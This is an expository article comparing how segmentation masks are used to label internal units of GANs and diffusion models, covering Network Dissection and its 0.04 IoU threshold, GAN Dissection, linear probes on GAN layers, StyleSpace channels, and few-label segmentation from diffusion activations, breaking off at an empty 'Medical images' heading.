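# Segmentation labels for the internal features of diffusion models, compared with GANs

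## What it means to label a feature with a segmentation mask

Semantic segmentation sorts the pixels of an image into classes such as "horse", "wheel" or "sky". The pixels of one class form a segmentation mask. Researchers usually get masks by annotating many images by hand and training a network to imitate the annotations. They have also found that networks trained only to generate images, without any masks, compute something close to masks. The intermediate numbers in such a network form small grids, and in some of these grids the high values appear almost only where the image shows a horse or a window.

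Researchers have used segmentation masks to label features in two families of image generator, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. The common question in these studies is whether a single component of a diffusion model represents one concept more or less cleanly than a single component of a GAN. The answer depends on how researchers assign a concept to a component and how close a match they require before calling the component a detector.

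### How the two kinds of generator make an image

A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data. Training pushes D towards telling real samples from generated ones, and G towards producing samples that D misclassifies. After training, only the generator is needed to produce images, and it makes each one in a single pass from latent vector to pixels. The GANs whose internals researchers have studied most are convolutional. Their generators start from a small grid and enlarge it over several layers to the size of the image.

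Diffusion models have no discriminator. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, mixed each training image with random noise and trained a single network to predict the noise. The network also receives the timestep t, which ranges from 1, where the image has almost no noise, to 1,000, where it is almost pure noise. To generate an image, the procedure starts from pure noise at t = 1,000, runs the network, removes part of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and repeats one timestep lower. In this original form, generating an image takes a thousand passes through the network.

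That network was a U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the grid in stages, and its decoder enlarges it again. Skip connections carry the encoder's grids to decoder layers of the same size, so that detail lost in the shrinking stays available. Many later diffusion models instead use a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and exchanges information between them.

### Units and activation maps

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. It computes each channel by applying one small set of weights at every position, so a channel measures the same pattern everywhere in the picture. A unit is one channel, or one neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer, which has a value at every patch. A unit's values are its activations, and the whole grid is its activation map. A layer with 512 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 512 units, each with a map of 1,024 numbers. If the picture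 is 256 × 256 pixels, each number corresponds to an 8 × 8 pixel square.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly, for any function that returns one number for an input, including a weighted combination of neurons or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary). The narrow sense suits the comparison between GANs and diffusion models better, because that comparison concerns the components that training produced. A search over all weighted combinations may well find a match for a concept in a layer where no single channel matches it closely.

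### Reading activations from a real photograph

Most hand-made masks are for real photographs, but a GAN generator cannot take a photograph as input. Researchers can either generate images and find masks for those, or search for a latent vector that reproduces the photograph, which is called inversion. Inversion loses information, and in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021), GAN features obtained by inversion gave worse segmentations than diffusion features on every dataset tested.

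A diffusion model accepts a photograph almost directly, thanks to a formula for the noisy image:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is a grid of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_s) over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at step s. The values of ᾱ_t are fixed and fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues increase β linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, which gives the image and the noise weights of about 0.99 and 0.17 at t = 50, and about 0.72 and 0.69 at t = 250. At t = 1,000 the image's weight is below 0.01.

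The formula can produce an image at any noise level in one step. A researcher picks a photograph and a noise level t, mixes in the noise, runs the network once and stores the activations. The network was trained on such inputs, so the photograph does not need to be inverted, and positions in the network's grids match positions in the photograph. Baranchuk and colleagues enlarge the stored maps to the size of the image, which gives every pixel its own list of activations. They use only the decoder's maps, reasoning that the skip connections already bring the encoder's activations into the decoder.

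Diffusion units are harder to label than GAN units. A GAN unit has one map per generated image, but a diffusion unit has a different map at each of a thousand noise levels. Each of those maps also varies with the random draw of ε, so Baranchuk and colleagues hold the noise fixed. A label for a diffusion unit therefore applies at a particular noise level t and may not fit at another.

### Network Dissection

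The standard way to label a unit with a concept comes from research on image classifiers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as a crude segmentation program and finds the concept it segments best. The paper introduces Broden, which merges several annotated datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to object parts, objects and whole scenes. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure requires no training, only forward passes through the network, and works as follows for each unit k.

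1. Run every image in the collection through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the level T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation masks by bilinear interpolation, and mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels form the unit's own mask, M_k.
4. Compare M_k with the mask L_c of every concept c by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together: IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|. The sums run over all images that have some label of the same category as c.
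5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU as the unit's label, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04.

A unit that passes counts as a detector for its concept. The number of different concepts with at least one detector, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors, measures how interpretable a layer is.

IoU is a harsh score. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 50 have an IoU of only 0.33, because together they cover 150. This harshness helps penalize labels that are too narrow or too wide, as Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate with a toy case. Six images show a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active on the first three. The label "pet" gets an IoU of 1, "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5. A score that counts only how many of the active images contain the concept would rate "animal" as highly as "pet". They tested 18 scores, and IoU was one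 of five that reliably marked down labels that were too narrow or too wide. They consider passing this test necessary for a good score, but not sufficient.

IoU is also used to evaluate complete segmentation systems, in which a trained model assigns a class to every pixel. The mean IoU (mIoU) averages the IoU of predicted and true masks over the classes and is usually given in per cent. Small classes count as much as large ones, so a system that reaches 90% on "wall" and 30% on "lamp", its only two classes, has an mIoU of 60%. An mIoU of 60% is not directly comparable with a dissection score of 0.04, although both use IoU, because the dissection score is computed for a single unit that was not trained to segment anything, using only the top 0.5% of its activations.

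The labels depend on that tight cut-off. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, varied it and found that looser cut-offs assign units to generic concepts such as colours and large regions. One of their units responds to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose enough cut-off both are best described as "brown". A dissection label thus describes a unit's strongest responses and may not describe the rest of its range.

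### The dispute over the 0.04 threshold

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023) calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and objects that nobody explained the choice. He points out that even the best examples shown reach an IoU of only about 30%. In ResNet, the classifier with the most detectors, few units exceed 4% with any concept, about a quarter of the concepts match a unit, and as many as 37 units match "airplane". He argues that a unit represents a concept only if the two overlap and removing the unit also damages the network's handling of that concept.

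In the original paper, Bau and colleagues wrote that a different IoU threshold changes how many units count as detectors, but that "relative orderings remain stable" across networks. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies the method to chest X-rays, keeps the threshold of 0.04 and defends it in the same way, arguing that the interesting quantity is the difference in detector counts between models.

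An IoU threshold of 0.04 is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones. Suppose a unit is active on exactly 0.5% of the pixels that enter the score. (The real share varies, since the score uses only images with labels of the right category.) If the concept also covers 0.5% of those pixels, the unit passes when 8% of its active pixels fall on the concept. This is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but 92% of the unit's strongest responses can still lie elsewhere, so calling it a "detector" overstates how well it picks out the concept. If the concept covers 10% of the pixels, 81% of the active pixels must fall on it. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, the unit cannot pass even if all its active pixels fall on the concept.

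Freiesleben's complaint about the 30% ceiling is weaker than it looks, because a perfectly selective unit for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels would score only 0.25, and the shortfall would come from the cut-off at the top 0.5%. His complaint about the threshold itself is sound for small objects and parts. There is also evidence that the ranking of labels can mislead. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) examines a unit of the classifier ResNet18 whose best-scoring concepts include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which look rather unlike each other. It also reports that images of the ocean are among those that activate another unit most, even though "ocean" has an IoU of 0 with that unit.

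Human judgement moderately supports the labels. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most activate each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier, and asked whether a given phrase described them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of descriptions written by humans.

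Stable orderings support using the method to compare networks, but they don't support a claim like "this unit represents lamps". Comparing GANs with diffusion models also goes beyond what Bau and colleagues checked, since their networks were all feature extractors of a broadly similar kind that take a clean image as input. Zhou and colleagues warn that the count of unique detectors may favour larger networks, so two generators with different layer widths and map sizes could differ in their counts for reasons that have little to do with how cleanly their units separate concepts.

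### Decodable, linearly decodable, unit-aligned

When someone writes that a network "represents" horses, the evidence may support any of three claims. The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that some classifier trained on the activations at each position can identify the pixels that belong to a horse. A stronger claim is that the concept is linearly decodable, meaning that the classifier only needs to compare a weighted sum of the units' activations with a threshold. Researchers call this kind of classifier a linear probe, and its weights define a direction in the space of activations. The strongest claim is that the concept is unit-aligned. In that case, the direction lies along the axis of a single unit, or very nearly, and one can read the concept off that unit's map.

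A small example shows how the last two claims differ. Sixteen pixels are divided equally among four concepts, A, B, C and D. A layer has four units, one for each concept, and each unit has activation 1 on its concept's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Every unit has an IoU of 1.0 with its concept, so the layer is as unit-aligned as possible.

We now mix the four units into four new ones, each a sum of the old units with weights of +½ or −½. The weights form a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2. A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, and its rows are at right angles to each other. We threshold each new unit at 0, so it fires wherever its activation is positive.

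| Pixels of concept | Mixed unit 1 | Mixed unit 2 | Mixed unit 3 | Mixed unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +½ | +½ | +½ | +½ |
| B | +½ | −½ | +½ | −½ |
| C | +½ | +½ | −½ | −½ |
| D | +½ | −½ | −½ | +½ |
| Best IoU with any concept | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mixed unit 1 fires on all sixteen pixels, so its IoU with any concept is 4/16, or 0.25. The other three units each fire on eight pixels, covering two whole concepts, so their IoU with each of those two is 4/8, or 0.5, and no unit singles out one concept any more.

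The mixing loses no information, however. Summing the four mixed units with a weight of ½ each recovers A, since the sum is 1 on every pixel of A and 0 on every pixel of B, C and D. The probes for the other concepts use the same weights, with signs taken from each concept's row of the table. Linear decodability is perfect before and after the mixing, but the individual units no longer align with the concepts. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, instead of the Hadamard matrix, to a real classifier layer, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

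The example also shows a problem with counting detectors. All four mixed units easily exceed the 0.04 threshold, including the one that fires everywhere (in the real procedure, the 0.5% rule would prevent a unit from doing that). For each unit, A ties with at least one other concept. If ties go to the letter that comes first alphabetically, all four units are labeled A, and the number of unique detectors drops from four to one even though the layer contains exactly the same information.

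A concept can also be decodable without being linearly decodable. Suppose a concept covers the pixels where exactly one of two units is active. A weighted sum that is high enough when either unit is active alone will be at least as high when both are, so no linear probe can separate these pixels from the rest. A probe with one hidden layer can, because it can compute the absolute difference between the two activations. When a study gets good masks by training a multi-layer network on activations, it shows that the concept is decodable, but the masks may partly result from the probe's own computation.

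Trained classifiers fall between the extremes of the worked example. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) kept dissection's 0.5% level and compared two ways of segmenting each of 682 Broden concepts: the best single unit in a layer, and a learned weighted combination of all the layer's thresholded maps. A single unit is a combination with one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so a unit-aligned concept is always linearly decodable too. On new images the combinations did better on average, and up to four times as well for some colours. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, performance peaked with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

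Dissection scores one unit at a time, so it misses concepts that a group of units represents jointly. Zhou and colleagues list this among the method's known biases. A low score can therefore mean either that a layer has no information about a concept or that it spreads the information over several units.

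## What dissection and linear classifiers found in GAN generators

Each layer of a Progressive GAN, a convolutional generator from 2018, computes its activations only from the previous layer's activations. Any one layer therefore holds all the information that goes into the finished picture, including where the table and the window are. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *GAN Dissection* that the question is how a generator's activations encode a visible concept, not whether they contain it. Researchers still had to find out whether a linear probe can read the concept and whether a single unit carries it.

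### Labels for single units

Bau and colleagues dissected Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens or churches. Generated images have no human-drawn masks, so they ran a segmentation network over the images and used its output instead. The network distinguishes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split the box around every object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as an extra class, so that a unit that responds only to the upper part of an object could get a label.

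The score is again an intersection over union:

IoU_{u,c} = E_z |(r_u↑ > t_{u,c}) ∧ s_c(x)| / E_z |(r_u↑ > t_{u,c}) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here x is the image generated from the latent vector z, r_u↑ is the activation map of unit u enlarged to the size of the image, and s_c(x) is the mask of concept c. E_z is an average over latent vectors, in practice over 1,000 generated images.

The threshold t_{u,c} differs from the one in Network Dissection, which marks the top 0.5% of a unit's activations whatever the concept. Bau and colleagues choose a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept:

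t_{u,c} = argmax_t I(r_u↑ > t ; s_c(x)) / H(r_u↑ > t , s_c(x))

I is the mutual information of the two masks, meaning how much knowing whether the unit exceeds t at a pixel reduces uncertainty about whether that pixel belongs to the concept. H is their joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 when the masks are independent and 1 when each determines the other. A threshold that keeps only a few pixels or the whole image gives a low ratio. The threshold is chosen on a separate set of images so that the choice doesn't inflate the unit's score.

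The fixed cut-off capped the score for large concepts. The new rule removes that cap by letting the unit's mask grow to the size of the concept. A GAN unit's IoU of 0.34 is therefore not evidence that GAN units are cleaner than the classifier units whose best scores were about 0.30.

One unit in the third layer of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables it marks differ in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so it does not simply respond to brown wood. If the unit's mask and the table masks had the same total area, an IoU of 0.34 would mean that about half of the unit's active pixels lie on tables. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables. In the fourth layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 units match sofas, and the best example shown has an IoU of 0.29. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*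 (2020) similarly reports that "oven" and "chair" each match many units in a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens.

In the charts in *GAN Dissection*, a unit matches a class when its IoU exceeds 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeds 0.75. Pixel accuracy is normally the share of pixels on which two masks agree, so the second condition matters only for large concepts. If a concept's mask and a unit's mask each cover 5% of the image, they agree on at least 90% of the pixels even if they do not overlap.

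Units that match objects are concentrated in the middle of the network. In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer has almost none, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and parts, and from layer 10 onwards the units match materials, edges and colours. The counts also depend on how the GAN was built, so there is no single GAN count to compare with a diffusion model's. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%, and normalizing the activations at each pixel raised the number of matching units by 19%.

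Zeroing 20 units chosen for an object class removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only shrank tables and chairs. Setting 20 door units to a high value at one position added a door there if the position was on a building, but not if it was in the sky or on a tree.

Bau and colleagues intervened on sets of units because they had found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. A unit can respond to sofas and little else and still be one of 65 that do, in which case the concept "sofa" is not represented by just one or a few units. Some of the 65 may specialize in the back or the seat, but we can't tell from the count alone.

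To check the labels against human judgement, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the image patches that most activate each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave 154 of these units a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had chosen. Most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". In a second test, most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. For the other five, people had seen only the top 20 images, while dissection had used 1,000. One unit that people called "sofa" covers ceilings more often when weaker responses are included.

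So the labels are good for units where people also see a concept. But for 311 of the 512 units, about 60%, no word appeared in half of the descriptions, even though this layer is one of those where object units are most frequent.

The segmentation network learned from photographs, so it may also mislabel unrealistic generated images. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms, some units got the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". Discarding the units that were most active on unrealistic images removed these labels. Such errors can also affect comparisons between generators of different image quality.

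### A linear readout of every layer

Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave up on single units and asked how simple a classifier can be if it may use all of them. Their Linear Semantic Extractor computes

S = Σ_i upsample(T_i · x_i)

where x_i holds the activations of layer i and T_i is a matrix with one row per class and one column per unit. At every position, T_i · x_i gives one weighted sum per class. The extractor enlarges these score maps to the size of the image and adds them up over all layers except the last, which outputs the image itself. Each pixel then gets the class with the highest total.

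Interpolation takes weighted averages, so enlarging a map before multiplying by T_i gives the same result as enlarging it afterwards. The whole extractor is therefore equivalent to a single matrix applied to the stacked activations of one pixel. For a StyleGAN2 trained on faces (StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 are later GANs than Progressive GAN), this matrix has 15 rows, one per class, and 5,568 columns. Each row is a direction in the 5,568-dimensional activation space, and the extractor assigns the pixel to the class whose direction has the largest dot product with the pixel's activations.

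Xu and Zheng trained the matrix on 51,200 generated images, with masks from a pretrained segmentation network, and tested it on 10,000 others. They compared it with two nonlinear extractors. One passes each layer through three convolutions with nonlinearities between them, and the other refines hidden layers step by step as the resolution increases. Both use 3 × 3 convolutions, so unlike the linear extractor, they can use information from neighbouring positions.

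The linear extractor still came close to the better nonlinear one. On StyleGAN2 faces, it reached an mIoU of 79.7%, against 81.0% for the nonlinear extractor. Across nine combinations of generator and image type, its mIoU was at most 3.5% lower in relative terms, except for StyleGAN on bedrooms and churches, where the gap was larger but under 8%. It also beat the second nonlinear extractor on all the bedroom and church generators, so the more complex network wasn't reliably better, and a stronger nonlinear network might widen the gap. Xu and Zheng deliberately left out full segmentation networks, because a network that can segment almost anything would reveal little about how the GAN encodes its concepts.

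IoU varies widely between classes. Linear decodability in these GANs is strong for large, common classes but doubtful for small, rare ones. On StyleGAN2 faces, the linear extractor reaches an IoU of 95.9% for skin but only 11.1% for hats. For earrings, it reaches 22.8% and the nonlinear extractor 34.0%, a far larger difference than in the averages. On StyleGAN bedrooms, using a nonlinear extractor raises the IoU for "light" from 11.0% to 24.1%.

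The mIoU values for scenes also depend on which classes were included. For bedrooms and churches, Xu and Zheng dropped every class on which all three extractors scored below 10%. This left 11 classes for the StyleGAN2 church generator but only 6 for the Progressive GAN one, so the Progressive GAN's higher mIoU (51.3% against 37.7%) does not show that its features are more readable.

An extractor this simple needs few labels. With 16 annotated images, it reached 88.1% of its full performance on StyleGAN2 faces (an mIoU of 70.2% instead of 79.7%), 78.3% on bedrooms, and 73.5% on churches. With a single image, it reached 69.8% on faces. DatasetGAN, a method for generating images together with their masks, also relies on a few annotated images.

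### Separating each class from all the others

The linear extractor compares scores across classes, which is a weaker test than separating each class from all the others with a single threshold. Suppose three classes A, B and C always have the values 1, 2 and 3 on a single axis x. If their scores are 0, x − 1.5 and 2x − 4, the highest score identifies every class correctly, but no single threshold on x separates B from both A and C.

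Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, therefore defined binary linear separability, which requires each class to have its own hyperplane separating it from all other classes. Each class k must have weights W_k and a constant b_k such that W_k x + b_k is above 1 for every pixel of the class and below −1 for every other pixel. This is linear decodability in the strict sense.

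They trained one such classifier, a support vector machine, for each class and compared it with a linear extractor of the earlier kind on the same activations and masks. The table shows the relative loss of mIoU in this experiment alongside the loss Xu and Zheng measured when they replaced a nonlinear extractor with a linear one, rounded to whole per cent.

| Generator | Images | Loss from linear instead of nonlinear (Xu and Zheng) | Loss from one cut per class instead of comparing scores (Xu and colleagues) |
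|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 2% | 1% |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 3% | 4% |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 3% | 4% |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 2% | 2% |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 8% | 17% |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 6% | 10% |
| Progressive GAN | Faces | 2% | 4% |
| Progressive GAN | Bedrooms | 3% | 11% |
| Progressive GAN | Churches | 3% | 5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that GAN features are generally separable in the binary sense, which requires every pixel to fall on the correct side of the boundary. That seems right for faces, but it is overstated for scenes, where the per-class classifier reaches an mIoU of only 30.9% on StyleGAN bedrooms and 33.7% on StyleGAN2 churches.

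Xu and Zheng had averaged the activations of each class in a face generator, assigned every pixel to the class with the nearest average, and found the result reasonable. Xu and colleagues measured this method on StyleGAN2 faces and got an mIoU of 49.6%, against 82.7% for a trained linear classifier. The pixels of a class therefore lie on the right side of a flat boundary but don't form a compact cloud around their average.

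Some of the classes that a probe learns from masks are already present in the activations, though the trained classifier recovers many more of the details. Xu and colleagues grouped the activations into many small clusters without labels, then repeatedly merged the cluster that was hardest to separate linearly with the one it was most often confused with. On StyleGAN2 faces, the resulting 26 clusters matched the segmentation network's classes with an mIoU of 56.3% (after the best assignment of clusters to classes), compared with 52.6% for ordinary k-means clustering.

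### Why a readable direction need not be a unit

These scores don't measure whether individual units correspond to single classes. As in the earlier example with four mixed units, the extractor's weights can undo any invertible mixing of a layer's units, so its mIoU is the same whether each class is represented by one unit or by all 5,568.

*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why a channel may respond to several unrelated concepts. The network may encode concepts in directions that don't line up with individual channels, or it may store more concepts than it has channels, so some concepts have to share a channel. The linear extractor could succeed in either case, because it only has to find about 15 directions among thousands of units.

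StyleGAN2 is a real example of the difference. It first turns the latent vector z into an intermediate vector w with 512 entries. From w, every layer computes one number per channel, the style parameter, which scales the variation in that channel's activation map. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) called the space of all these numbers S and compared it with the spaces of z and w. They sampled 500,000 latent vectors for a face generator, labelled the images with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair or smiling, and trained regressors to predict 31 attributes from each space. They compared the spaces on informativeness, which is the accuracy of the prediction, disentanglement, which is high when each entry captures at most one attribute, and completeness, which is high when at most one entry controls each attribute.

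| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The spaces w and S are almost equally informative. They have to be close because each style parameter is a weighted sum of the entries of w plus a constant, so any linear readout of S is also a linear readout of w. The spaces differ in how well the attributes correspond to individual entries.

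Wu and colleagues then looked for channels that affect one region of the picture. For each channel, they computed how strongly each position in the image changes when the style parameter changes. They kept as many of the most affected positions as a semantic region contains and measured how much these overlapped with the region. A channel passed if the same region had the largest overlap in most of 1,000 images and the next most frequent region had it in at most half as many. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels passed, most of them for clothes or hair. The generators for bedrooms and cars had 421 and 913 such channels. Among the four channels for the ear, separate ones control whether the ear is visible, what shape it has, and whether it wears an earring.

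This is the best evidence that single GAN channels can stand for single concepts. It is stronger than a dissection label in one respect, because it measures how a channel changes the image. But a channel that controls earrings may not have an activation map that outlines them, so these counts don't translate into IoU scores. More than two thirds of the face generator's channels failed the test, and Wu and colleagues judged by eye that each localized channel controls a single attribute.

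### Units that change meaning with the condition

Most of these studies use generators that produce one kind of picture. In *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) dissected GANs trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 types of scene. One was class-conditional, so it receives the desired scene type along with the latent vector. The other, which they call self-conditioned, receives a cluster index in place of the scene type. The clusters come from grouping the discriminator's features during training, without human labels.

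Liu and colleagues dissected the generators under 20 conditions, one at a time. In one layer of the class-conditional GAN, 562 of the 1,024 units changed concept between conditions, as did 663 in the self-conditioned GAN. Some units that draw people under one condition draw trees under another. Others, including some for water and sky, keep their concept across several conditions. Both generators had more interpretable units than an unconditional GAN trained on the same scenes, so a generator can have many interpretable units even when many of their labels hold only under one condition.

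The figures of 562 and 663 probably overstate the instability. Some labels must change because the pictures do, since a unit cannot match trees in a scene type that has none, and a unit that responds to upright shapes would count as a person detector in one scene type and a tree detector in another. The IoU threshold was again 0.04, low enough that a small difference in IoU could switch a unit between two weak matches. Still, more than half of the layer changed labels, and a Progressive GAN trained only on bedrooms cannot be tested this way. A similar problem arises at every step of a diffusion model, because the noise level is also a condition, and many diffusion models take a text prompt as well.

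## Segmenting images from a few labels with diffusion activations

The linear extractors for GANs segment images that the generator made. A diffusion model also accepts real photographs, so Baranchuk and colleagues developed a segmentation method that trains a classifier on the activations from a few hand-labeled photographs and applies it to new ones. It was not obvious that this would work, because the network is trained only to predict noise, which doesn't explicitly require it to distinguish a horse's mane from its neck.

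### From a photograph to a mask

The method starts with a diffusion model trained on many unlabelled pictures of one kind, such as horses, cats, bedrooms or faces. An annotator draws segmentation masks for 20 to 50 photographs of the same kind. The paper's title calls the method "label-efficient" because it needs few masks, though it still needs many unlabelled pictures. The rest of the method takes four steps.

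1. Extract a labelled photograph's activations as described earlier, at t = 50, 150 and 250, from five of the U-Net's 18 decoder blocks. These are blocks 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12, numbered from the deepest and coarsest to the shallowest.
2. Stack the enlarged maps. Each pixel now has 8,448 numbers, which are the activations of 2,816 units at three noise levels.
3. Train ten small classifiers independently to predict a pixel's class from its 8,448 numbers.
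4. For a new photograph, repeat steps 1 and 2, let each classifier choose a class for every pixel, and take the majority vote.

Each classifier is a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers, which have 128 and 32 neurons when there are fewer than 30 classes, and 256 and 128 otherwise. It classifies each pixel without access to the neighbouring pixels, unlike the nonlinear extractors that Xu and Zheng trained on GANs. Any information about a pixel's surroundings must therefore come from the U-Net.

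A few photographs are enough partly because every pixel is a training example. One picture of 256 × 256 pixels supplies 65,536 examples, and 40 bedroom photographs supply 2.6 million. These totals overstate the variety, since neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and a class such as "chandelier" may occur in only a few of the 40 rooms. The method also needs a lot of memory, because the activations for a single picture come to about 554 million numbers, or 2.2 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

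### Which blocks and noise levels matter

Baranchuk and colleagues chose the blocks and noise levels after a separate experiment on horses and faces. For each decoder block at many noise levels, they trained a classifier on 20 images and tested it on 20 others. At high noise levels, the activations were nearly useless in every block. Scores rose as the noise fell, and the middle blocks of the decoder did best at every noise level.

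Object size shifts this pattern somewhat. A classifier can recognize classes that cover large areas at higher noise levels than small ones. Large classes also do relatively better with deeper blocks and small classes with shallower ones, though the middle blocks were best for both. This order matches how a diffusion model generates a picture, with the overall layout emerging before the details. At noise levels where the layout has not yet appeared, a classifier has little to work with.

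The classes also appear without any labels. Baranchuk and colleagues ran k-means, which groups pixels with similar activations, with five clusters on the face model. In block 6 the clusters formed coarse regions, and in block 12 they separated finer parts of the face but made less sense as large regions. At t = 800 they barely matched the image. The evidence is a set of example images, with no score. It also doesn't show whether each unit carries one concept or the units share concepts, because k-means uses only the distances between activation vectors, which the Hadamard mixing doesn't change.

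The particular noise sample hardly mattered. Using one fixed noise pattern gave an mIoU of 49.3% on bedrooms and 59.1% on faces, and drawing fresh noise throughout training and testing gave 48.9% and 59.3%.

### Results with 20 to 50 labelled photographs

Baranchuk and colleagues compared their method with two self-supervised networks, MAE and SwAV, which learn from unlabelled images but do not generate new ones. MAE learns to reconstruct missing patches of an image, and SwAV learns to assign different views of one image to the same cluster. The researchers trained both on the same unlabelled images as the diffusion model and put the same kind of classifier on top. The table gives the mIoU in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs on different data splits. The number in each test set's name is its number of classes.

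| Test set | Labelled images | Test images | Diffusion | MAE | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom-28 | 40 | 20 | 49.4 ± 1.9 | 45.0 ± 2.0 | 42.4 ± 1.7 |
| FFHQ-34 (faces) | 20 | 20 | 59.1 ± 1.4 | 58.8 ± 1.1 | 56.9 ± 1.3 |
| Cat-15 | 30 | 20 | 53.7 ± 3.3 | 52.4 ± 2.3 | 45.1 ± 2.1 |
| Horse-21 | 30 | 30 | 65.0 ± 0.8 | 63.4 ± 1.4 | 54.0 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA-19 (faces) | 20 | 500 | 59.9 ± 1.0 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 52.4 ± 1.3 |
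| ADE-Bedroom-30 | 50 | 650 | 34.6 ± 1.7 | 31.7 ± 1.8 | 30.6 ± 1.6 |

The diffusion activations came first on all six sets, as they also did against GAN features, but their lead over MAE is small. On FFHQ-34 and Cat-15 it is less than the spread between runs, and the first four test sets contain only 20 or 30 photographs each. The two large test sets give better evidence, and there the lead is 2.1 and 2.9 points. SwAV trails by much more on horses and cats. Baranchuk and colleagues suspect that its training suppresses the detail needed for fine-grained classes, such as the tear duct and the lower eyelid, which FFHQ-34 labels separately.

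The mIoU falls quickly as labels get scarcer. For bedrooms, it is 49.4% with 40 labelled images, 46.2% with 20 and 38.2% with 10. For cats, it drops from 53.7% with 30 labelled images to 42.0% with 10, and for horses from 65.0% to 56.9%. The paper gives no such series for MAE, so it doesn't show whether diffusion activations hold up better than others when labels are very few. The score for cats also fell, to 47.9%, when the annotators labelled pictures generated by the diffusion model instead of real photographs.

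To test robustness, Baranchuk and colleagues trained the classifiers on clean bedroom and horse photographs and then applied 18 kinds of corruption to the test photographs. The diffusion method, MAE and SwAV all got worse as the corruption got stronger, but the diffusion method performed best at every reported severity.

These results show that the classes are decodable, but not that they are linearly decodable, since every classifier had two hidden layers and the paper includes no linear one for comparison. Baranchuk and colleagues also tried classifiers that were twice as wide or twice as deep, and the results barely changed, so classifier size was not the limit. On bedrooms the wider and deeper versions reached 49.5% and 49.3%, against 49.4% for the original, and on faces 59.1% and 58.9%, against 59.1%. A simpler classifier might have done as well or much worse, and these results do not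 show which. They are even further from showing that single units carry the classes, because each classifier's first layer mixes all 8,448 numbers.

### Medical images

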